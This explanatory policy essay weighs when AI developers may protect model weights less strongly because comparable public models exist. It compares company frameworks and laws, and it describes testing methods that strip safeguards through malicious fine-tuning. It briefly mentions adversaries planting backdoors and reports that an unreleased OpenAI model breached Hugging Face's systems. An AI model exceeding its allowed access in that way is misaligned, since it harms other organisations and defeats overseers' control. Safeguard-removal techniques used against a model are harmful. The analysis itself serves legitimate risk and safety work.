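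Each kind of misuse also needs its own estimate of added risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers had used such tools for years, but considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people, which had previously taken some skill. The judgment about software flaws is now old, and Anthropic has since withheld Mythos 5 from general release because of its cyber abilities. The contrast between the two cases still matters, because a model can match public models at one kind of misuse and far exceed them at another.

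Each class of attacker should be considered separately because a security level does not affect them all equally. Moving from SL2 to SL3 should stop many criminal groups but would hardly hinder a top-priority state operation. If a state is the only attacker that would gain much from the model, SL3 prevents little of the harm. Adding up the harm prevented for each class overstates the benefit, since a second theft of the same model usually adds less harm than the first, but the error is small as long as thefts are unlikely.

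Researchers already use parts of this method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts cyberattack scenarios by RAND's attacker classes, from phishing by an OC1 amateur to ransomware attacks on small firms by an OC3 group. For each scenario, it estimates the risk if nobody gains anything from AI and the added risk if all attackers make full use of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the same approach more generally, relies on historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers.

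Neither work covers the theft of weights, for which there are hardly any historical frequencies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. Estimates of *p* and *q* therefore have to come mainly from expert judgement, such as the feasibility scores behind RAND's scale.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is only one class of attacker. The higher security level costs an extra $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If no comparable model is public, a theft does $2 billion of harm. The higher level then reduces the expected harm by 15 per cent of $2 billion, or $300 million a year, which is three times its extra cost.

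If open-weight models already allow 90 per cent of that harm, a theft adds only $200 million. The benefit of the higher level then falls to $30 million, which is less than the $100 million it costs. The higher level breaks even when a theft adds about $667 million of harm, which happens when public models allow about 67 per cent of the total.

Theft of the weights might also cause $500 million of harm that would be impossible with public models, for example if a rival learned from the weights how the company builds its models. The marginal harm would then rise to $700 million and the benefit of the higher security level to $105 million, so the higher level would again be worth its cost.

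| Case | Harm a theft adds | Yearly benefit of the higher level | Worth $100 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable public model | $2 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| Public models allow 67% of the harm | $667 million | $100 million | Break-even |
| Public models allow 90% of the harm | $200 million | $30 million | No |
| Public models allow 90%, but a theft does $500 million of other harm | $700 million | $105 million | Yes, just |

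The last result is too close to rely on, because nobody can estimate the chance of theft to within a percentage point. If the higher level cut that chance to 6 per cent instead of 5, the benefit would be $98 million and the answer would change again.

The break-even share also depends on how dangerous the model is. If a theft could do $20 billion of harm instead of $2 billion, public models would already have to make about 97 per cent of that harm possible to justify the lower level. At $200 billion, the share would be 99.7 per cent. A public model that is roughly as good can therefore justify lower security for a moderately dangerous model, but not for one that might help to cause a catastrophe. Google does not require a closer match for more dangerous abilities, and uses the same wording for all its capability thresholds, including the one for automated AI research.

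Dividing the attackers into classes can also change the result. Suppose that the 20 per cent chance of theft consists of 15 points from criminal groups and 5 points from a hostile state, and that the higher level cuts these to 2 and 3, so the total still falls to 5 per cent. Public models already allow 90 per cent of what the criminals could do, so their theft adds $200 million of harm. The state has the engineers and computing power to build on the stolen model, so its theft adds the full $2 billion.

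The higher level prevents $26 million of harm from the criminals and $40 million from the state. The total of $66 million is less than the cost because this level barely hinders states, even though a theft by the state would do ten times as much damage as one by the criminals. A still higher level that cut the state's chance of stealing the model to 1 per cent would prevent $80 million of harm from the state alone, though it would surely cost more. A company that compares only neighbouring levels could therefore overlook a larger step that was worth taking.

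### Whose costs and whose harm?

The formula gives the right answer for society only if it includes everyone's harm. Suppose there is no comparable public model and the company bears a tenth of the harm from a theft. The higher level is then worth only $30 million to the company, so a purely selfish company would turn down protection worth $300 million to society as a whole. The value to society would also be $30 million if public models already allowed 90 per cent of the harm, so an outsider who saw only the company's decision could not tell which calculation the company had used.

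The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's proposal for SL5, gives the example of a foreign adversary planting backdoors in an AI system to exploit in a war, which would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime. This is sabotage, which the formula leaves out because it counts only theft. Strong security helps against both, but a public model does not protect a hospital or an army whose own model has a backdoor.

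A company's losses from tighter security can be larger or smaller than society's. If tighter security delays a release and customers go to a rival, the company counts the whole loss, but for society the rival's gain offsets much of it. If security slows medical research, the company's accounts don't include the harm to people who wait longer for a treatment.

Preparing for a higher security level and operating at it are separate costs. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so, which requires early investments. A company could reasonably pay for these preparations but put off the operating costs while a comparable model is public. Without the preparations, it might not be able to raise its security in time for a later model with no public equivalent.

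Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits this kind of decision. They consider it a poor fit for safety-critical settings with high uncertainty, and they note that it handles hard-to-quantify harms poorly. One alternative they list is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It involves testing each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one best estimate.

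In the worked example, a robust approach would favour the higher level whenever a theft might add very great harm. A company that wrongly chose the higher level would waste at most $100 million a year. If it wrongly chose the lower level when a theft would add $20 billion of harm, its expected loss would be $2.9 billion a year. This difference is a good reason not to base the decision on a single estimate, but it doesn't refute the argument for a lower level. If a company could show that the marginal harm was small in nearly every plausible future, the robust approach would favour the lower level too.

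### Absolute and marginal harm

Absolute harm is the total harm from AI misuse, whichever model the attackers use. In the worked example, attackers who have the stolen model can do $2 billion of harm whether or not a comparable model is public. The public model only changes how much of that harm depends on the theft. A public model that lets anyone do $1.8 billion of harm makes the world more dangerous, but it also means that preventing a theft averts less harm.

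Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible. It is also easier than measuring absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their likelihood. But they are wary of companies that measure marginal risk against their competitors. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

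Older industries often set absolute limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator can't exceed the limit on the grounds that another plant is riskier. European transport regulation offers a precedent for a comparative approach, the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But regulators have already approved those existing systems, whereas nobody has to approve an open-weight model before it becomes part of the baseline for AI.

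A public model reduces the marginal harm of stealing a comparable one because the same attackers could use either model for the same crime. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* describes the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems. It compares AI developers to a badly secured virus laboratory that has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic and excuses itself by what other laboratories do. The laboratory would clearly be in the wrong, but marginal reasoning doesn't excuse it, because the risk of an accident there adds to the risk from other laboratories. If two such laboratories operate independently, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic in a given month is 1.99 per cent, so the second adds almost a full percentage point.

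The criticism is more convincing when the risks are very high. A commenter on the post imagines three developers who each pose an independent 80 per cent risk. If the risk is of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 99.2 per cent, and stopping one developer would only reduce it to 96 per cent. Each developer could truthfully claim to add about three percentage points, although any one alone would be intolerably dangerous.

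Marginal harm is the right measure for deciding how much to spend on preventing a theft, because security can't undo what public models already allow. But marginal harm can't be used to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. If the total is too high, it has to be reduced in other ways, such as better defences or limits on what developers release.

### Choosing a baseline

An estimate of marginal harm means little without a baseline, the situation to which the model adds harm. Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two main kinds in their workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent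 about specifying which kind they use.

| Baseline | What the marginal harm then measures | Usefulness for decisions about theft |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | Everything the model adds to older tools, such as web search | Shows how dangerous the model is, but overstates what a theft adds once similar models are public |
| Models available last year, or on another fixed date | The growth in risk since that date | Reveals gradual growth, but misses newer public models |
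| The company's own previous model | What the new version adds | Useful for testing a new version, but not for theft if the old version is closed too |
| A rival's closed model | What the model adds if attackers can also use the rival's | Relevant only if attackers can steal the rival's model or get round its safeguards |
| Current open-weight models | What a thief gains over a free download | Closest to the formula, but it shifts with each new release |

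The baseline for judging theft should be whatever attackers can already get. Google's phrase "publicly available models" could include both open-weight models and models that anyone can use through a paid account. A paid service keeps its safeguards, so even one with the same abilities is a poor substitute for a stolen copy for an attacker.

Google's phrase "weaker security" seems to refer to closed models, since the weights of an open-weight model are not protected at all. But a thief would have to steal a closed model before using it in place of the one in question. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) argues that one developer's security is worth much less to society if other developers don't match it. Whether that justifies weaker security is a separate question from whether a thief could download an equal model.

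Post-AI baselines have a serious drawback, because they shift as new models are released. Alaga and Chen warn that each new model may appear only slightly riskier than what is already available while the cumulative risk grows unacceptable. If each model allows 10 per cent more harm than the one before, and everyone accepts each increase, the harm after ten such increases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth and calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to judge each open-weight release against their own last one.

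A post-AI baseline can still be right for decisions about theft despite this drift, because guarding a closed model more closely won't return harm to its 2023 level if an equally capable open-weight model exists. But if everyone uses only post-AI baselines, nobody is measuring the total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers make clear which baseline they use, share more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

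### Google's two baselines

Google uses a pre-AI baseline for its misuse thresholds but a post-AI baseline for its exception for comparable public models, so a model can cross a threshold and still qualify for lower security.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers could do $500 million of harm without any generative AI, $2.3 billion with today's open-weight models, and $2.5 billion if they also had Google's model. Google's model allows $2 billion more harm than attackers could do without generative AI, which might put it over a threshold with a recommended level of 2+. But it adds only $200 million to what they could do with the open-weight models, so Google could decide that it isn't meaningfully different from what is public and recommend a lower level.

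The two comparisons are consistent because they serve different purposes. The threshold identifies a dangerous ability. When a model reaches it, Google must also review the model's safeguards and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before releasing the model outside the company. If Google defined the thresholds against public models instead, an equally dangerous model might never reach one, and Google might not do these reviews. The fixed baseline also stops a threshold from rising each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

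The drawback is that an outsider who learns that a Google model has crossed a threshold can't assume its weights have the recommended protection. The outsider would also have to know whether Google had used the exception for comparable public models, and which models it had compared its own with.

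## Which company policies and laws allow lower security, and on what terms?

Several rules let a developer protect its weights less strongly. Google's framework has an exception for models that resemble public ones and another provision besides, OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses about careless competitors, and the European Union exempts some models from its main security duties. The rules share the rationale that security prevents little harm if attackers have other options, but they compare different things.

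The EU's exemption is in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a short section on marginal risk. Williams and colleagues found comparisons with competitors in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that companies and other organisations had published by October 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

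| Rule | When it applies | What it weakens | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, recommended levels (2026) | The model is not "meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security | The recommended security level | None stated |
| Google, adequacy of security (2026) | Google's security matches or exceeds that of similar models | The security Google applies | None stated |
| AI Office, Commitment 6 (2025) | The model is inferior to at least one downloadable model | All of the Code's weight-security duties | None stated |
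| OpenAI (2025) | Another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | Safeguards in that area, arguably including weight security | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk; public notice; stay above the rival |
| Anthropic (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic's own restrictions | Consultation with governments |
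| Anthropic (2024 to 2025) | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures | Required safeguards, including weight security | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to act |
| Meta (2025) | The catastrophe could happen without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical | None stated |
| Microsoft (2025) | The model adds little to available tools, including open-weight models | The model's capability rating | None stated |
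| Amazon (2025) | The model adds little to public research and existing tools | Whether the model reaches a threshold | None stated |

These rules take three logical forms:

- Inferiority: at least one public model is more capable than the developer's model.
- Equivalence: the developer's model can do nothing important that public models can't.
- Parity: the developer protects its model at least as well as others protect similar models.

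Inferiority and equivalence concern what models can do, which directly affects how much harm a theft would add. Parity doesn't require a public model, because it concerns how well companies guard their models. If three companies each kept an equally dangerous model at SL2, each could cite the other two to justify that level, even if none of the three models were public.

A model that is inferior to a public one should normally also pass an equivalence test, since a thief would gain nothing from it. A model that equals a public one passes the equivalence test but fails an inferiority test. Requiring inferiority therefore excludes some models from lower security even though their theft would do little extra harm, but it leaves some room for errors in measuring capabilities.

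### When a downloadable model is better

The EU's exemption is the only inferiority rule in the table. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and keep their models secure. The requirement currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act gives little detail, so the Code describes one way to comply. Regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, which gives developers a strong incentive to sign. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral expressed support for the Code, while Meta said it wouldn't sign.

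Commitment 6 of the Code covers weight security. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For any other model, the duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it withdraws the model from sale before then.

A developer whose model isn't exempt must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to cover insiders and outside attackers without state backing, roughly the people Google had in mind for level 2+. It also has to cover any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer whose model only equals a public one could perhaps argue that it doesn't expect a state to attack, but it would still have to cover its own employees.

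Appendix 4 lists the measures that should meet this goal. For example, the developer should:

- keep a register of every device that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt stored weights, and decrypt them only into temporary memory for legitimate use;
- check at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights;
- run background checks on staff who could read or alter them;
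- test its defences with simulated attacks.

Some measures, including chips that shield weights while the model is running, apply only "as appropriate". A developer may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, or phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The AI Office doesn't require a particular RAND level, but developers must explain to the office how far their security aligns with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's report.

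None of these duties apply to an exempt model. Commitment 6 then requires no security level for it at all, rather than a lower one, such as SL2 instead of SL3. However, the AI Act contains no such exemption, and the Code states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that left an inferior model's weights unprotected would be relying heavily on regulators to accept the Code's exemption.

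Commitment 6 also doesn't specify how to compare two models. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at biology but better at finding software flaws, and it isn't clear whether such a model counts as inferior. The Code's general rule of interpretation favours readings that serve the purpose of reducing serious risks, so a developer should probably show that its model is inferior in every dangerous ability.

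Appendix 2 of the Code requires a much more careful comparison before a developer can skip some other duties, such as outside testing. The developer's model must be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires it to score no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of both general and dangerous abilities. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and allow a wide margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another one or take on the duties it had skipped. Commitment 6 has none of these requirements, although its exemption covers every measure in Appendix 4.

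### When public models are about as good

Google's equivalence exception is easier to meet than the EU's exemption, because a model only has to lack meaningful differences from public ones. The exception is also less definite. Google recommends a minimum security level for the whole field at each threshold and may adjust that level if its understanding of the risks changes. It gives the comparison with public models as an example of such a change, so it could also lower a level for reasons it hasn't listed, and it doesn't say how far the level would fall.

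Google doesn't promise to announce such an adjustment. It aims to inform governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but it presumably wouldn't describe a model that way if it had decided that lower security was enough.

Microsoft and Amazon make a similar comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote date from February 2025. Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools and information, explicitly including current open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Amazon's only example is internet search, so it isn't clear whether other AI models count.

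The stage at which a company compares its model with public ones affects what outsiders can learn. Under Google's approach, a dangerous model can cross a misuse threshold even if an equally capable model is public, and Google must then decide whether to use an exception. Under Microsoft's approach, the same model might never get a high rating, so Microsoft would have no exception to use or report.

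Under Meta's rule, a model meets the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If an open-weight model could enable the same attack, Meta's model wouldn't be critical. Read literally, the rule would have the same effect if the alternative were a rival's closed model. Two companies could each build a model capable of enabling the same catastrophe, and neither model would be necessary for it because the other existed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

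### When rivals protect their models no better

Google's other provision, a parity rule, leaves the recommended level unchanged but allows Google to accept a lower one for its own model. Google may judge its model's security adequate if it matches or exceeds the security of other models with "similar capabilities or risk profiles". Those models don't have to be public. Google also doesn't specify how many of them it must match, so the standard could be as low as the least careful developer's security, if matching one model is enough, or as high as the most careful developer's, if Google must match them all.

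The phrase "risk profiles" widens the choice further, because two models could pose similar overall risks but have different dangerous abilities. Google also gives this comparison only as an example of how it might judge its security adequate.

Williams and colleagues found no comparison with competitors in Google's first framework, from May 2024. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Google had removed that sentence by September 2025, when its framework already contained the equivalence exception in its current wording.

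OpenAI attaches more conditions to its rule. It could lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are more protective.

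These conditions vary in strength. The public notice is valuable because it lets outsiders see that OpenAI has used the rule. The duty to protect its model better than the rival does is demanding if the rival guards its own model fairly well, but it means little if the rival's model is open-weight, because any protection of the weights would then be enough. The condition about overall risk covers only severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A change that made $5 billion of cybercrime more likely could therefore satisfy the condition.

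The rival's model also only has to reach the same threshold, not match the capability of OpenAI's model. If the rival's model is barely over the threshold and OpenAI's is far above it, OpenAI could give public notice and prove that its protection is better, even though theft of its model would add a great deal of harm. The condition about overall risk would then have to prevent OpenAI from wrongly lowering its security.

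OpenAI can take competitors into account without using this rule. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the rule's conditions to that judgement, so rivals' behaviour could play a part without any public notice.

OpenAI added the clause on rivals to its framework in April 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises that the framework will better reflect what future models can do, but does not mention the clause. OpenAI was still using the existing framework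 on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability.

When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical capability, it immediately introduced stronger protection and encryption for weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A clause that allows lower security when rivals are careless is of little use to the first company to reach a threshold, because no rival has reached it yet.

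Anthropic's clause was originally much narrower. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

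In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one. It might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's justification in 2023 was that it might need to move faster to help prevent a catastrophe, but from 2024 it argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It no longer had to consult governments first, though it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI, it set no minimum for its safeguards relative to the other developer's. Anthropic kept the clause in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025.

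Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from 24 February 2026, made an exception allowing lower security less important at the highest security levels. Anthropic now only recommends SL4 to the industry and hasn't promised to meet it, so it doesn't need an exception from that level. The policy now covers competitors in a separate appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which is still in version 3.4, from July.

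Comparisons with other developers' models also belong in the risk reports that version 3.0 introduced. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports should be candid about cases where Anthropic's models pose a high absolute risk but add little marginal risk. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A risk report can serve that purpose better than a clause that a company might use without explanation, if Anthropic doesn't redact the comparison.

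### Weight security or safeguards?

A public model may justify weaker weight security without justifying weaker safeguards. The EU's exemption covers only weight security, and Commitment 5 of the Code, which deals with safeguards such as monitoring and refusals, has no matching exemption. A developer could therefore be allowed to leave a model's weights unguarded but still have to make its safeguards robust to attempts to get round them. Williams and colleagues, one of whom helped draft the Code as a vice-chair, find it unclear whether EU law allows comparisons with competitors for safeguards.

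Google has separate rules for misuse safeguards and security. When it assesses safeguards against misuse, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same threshold with less effective safeguards. Its security exceptions do not limit the comparison to other companies' models, so Google could apparently compare a closed model with an open-weight model it had released itself.

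For its AI research thresholds, Google doesn't list public models among the considerations for safeguards, but it keeps both security exceptions. One plausible reason for the omission is that a misaligned model can cause damage inside the company that developed it, whatever models other people have. This doesn't explain why comparisons with other models should be enough to lower security for weights that Google would otherwise recommend protecting at level 3 or 4.

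Anthropic's clause of 2024 and 2025 covered both security and deployment, because its required safeguards included standards for each. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk mentions only safeguards, and it is unclear whether that term includes security. OpenAI's table of thresholds lists security controls under the heading of safeguards, and a passage on Critical models explains "safeguards" as "safety and security controls". Elsewhere, OpenAI names safeguards and security controls separately and gives security its own appendix. OpenAI may have been thinking mainly of misuse through its services, but the wording does not clearly prevent it from applying the clause to weights.

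### American rules

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law has no exemption for models that resemble public ones, but it also sets no minimum security level, so each company chooses its own. A company could probably write an exception like Google's into its framework and use it without breaking the law.

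California's SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook. The exclusion doesn't cover information that is otherwise available only from an open-weight model. This is nearly the reverse of the EU exemption, which depends entirely on other AI models.

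A company can also use separate documents for legal compliance and for its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its published framework under SB 53 and as its public summary for the EU Code. It covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, access approval by several people and detailed logs. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s section on accepting risk refers to risk tiers and safety margins, but it has no equivalent of the clause on careless rivals.

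As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach. It relies on companies to publish their protections and sets no RAND level. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which explains why the Act depends on company policies.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, so it doesn't legally require any particular level of weight security.

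### One model under different rules

Suppose a developer's closed model scores 78 per cent on a test of help with biological weapons, which is over the developer's threshold, and 55 per cent on a test of cyberattacks, which is below it. The best open-weight model scores 80 and 40 per cent respectively. A rival has a closed model with nearly the same scores as the developer's and protects it at SL2. The developer is also at SL2 and wants to avoid the cost of level 2+.

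| Rule | May the developer stay at SL2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU exemption | Probably not through the exemption | The model is better at cyberattacks than the open-weight model |
| Google, equivalence | Probably | The open-weight model matches it in biology, the only area over a threshold |
| Google, parity | Yes | The rival has the same level for a similar model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Perhaps | The open-weight model has no protected weights, but OpenAI must meet its other conditions and "safeguards" must include security |
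| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Yes | The open-weight model has passed the threshold without equivalent measures; Anthropic must acknowledge the risk and lobby |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Not under its current plan | ASL-3 protections continue to apply to its models |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Possibly | The model adds nothing to open-weight models in biology and might not get a high rating |
| SB 53 | Depends | The developer must follow whatever framework it has published |

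If the open-weight model didn't exist, the developer could no longer use Google's equivalence exception, but Google's parity exception would still allow SL2, even though a thief would gain far more from the model. OpenAI's clause would probably require more than SL2, since the developer would have to protect its model better than the rival does.

If the open-weight model instead improved to 60 per cent on the cyber test and was also better at everything else, the closed model would be clearly inferior. The EU's rule would then go from one of the strictest in the table to the most permissive, and the developer would no longer need a Security Goal or any of the measures in Appendix 4. Under Google's exception, the developer would still have to choose a lower level and judge it adequate.

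## How can a developer show that its model adds little to what is public?

Neither the EU's exemption for inferior models nor Google's exception for comparable ones specifies how to compare a model with what is public. A developer must therefore choose which abilities to test, which version of each model to use and how small the gap must be, and those choices can determine the result.

### What a fair comparison needs

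Both models have to attempt the same dangerous tasks, because general benchmarks are a poor guide to dangerous abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, against three closed American models. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into an attack.

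| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well as GLM-5.2 in science and mathematics, but its score for building exploits was nearly 80 per cent higher. If Anthropic had compared the two models only on science and mathematics, it could honestly have reported no meaningful difference. Averaging all four tests would also understate the gap, so a developer should report a separate result for each kind of harm.

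A developer should compare its model with the best public model for each task, because attackers can download several models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, first among open-weight models on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, but a different model might be the best at biology.

Testers also have to put equal effort into drawing out each model's best performance, and it isn't obvious what counts as equal. In the simulated network attacks reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An equal budget in dollars would have given DeepSeek's model about 70 attempts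 for each one by Opus. But a thief wouldn't pay Anthropic's prices to run a stolen copy of Opus, so that isn't clearly fairer.

If a developer can't put equal effort into both models, it should put more into its own, because too little effort there makes a theft look less harmful than it would be. Too little effort on the public model has the opposite effect, which might lead the developer to overspend on security but doesn't endanger anyone else.

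Testers should also remove the safeguards from both models, as a thief would. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, covers several configurations of OpenAI's closed model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. An early configuration without external filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while an updated one refused them all. A developer that tested only the updated configuration would have measured its refusals, not what a thief could get from the weights.

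When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and its rivals, it had the closed models' external filters switched off but left every model's trained refusals in place. According to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to undo even training designed to resist tampering.

UK AISI and its research partners found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting this kind of tampering as defences added after training. A public model trained on filtered data may therefore lack dangerous knowledge even after someone removes its refusals, so a developer can't assume it is as capable in biology as its general scores suggest.

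### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The fullest public example of such a comparison concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how dangerous someone with its weights could make the model. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights, but the method applies equally well to stolen weights.

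The researchers considered an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, and trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release the resulting models. A leading state could spend far more than this attacker, so the study is weaker evidence of what such a state could do with the weights.

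In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

| Biology test | Score of human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
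| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about making biological weapons | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio | Varies | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

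The fine-tuned model beat the experts' score on the long answers, but no model matched the experts on either test of lab protocols. The difference matters because written answers are easier to find online than the practical skill needed to fix an experiment that has gone wrong.

The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the cyber results, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them.

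The only baseline in the cyber comparison was o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered safe enough to sell. The results showed that gpt-oss was no better than o3, but they could not show whether it added anything to the open-weight models people could already download.

OpenAI used the study to answer two questions about the release. The first was whether gpt-oss could become dangerous in absolute terms. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below High in both areas. The second was whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

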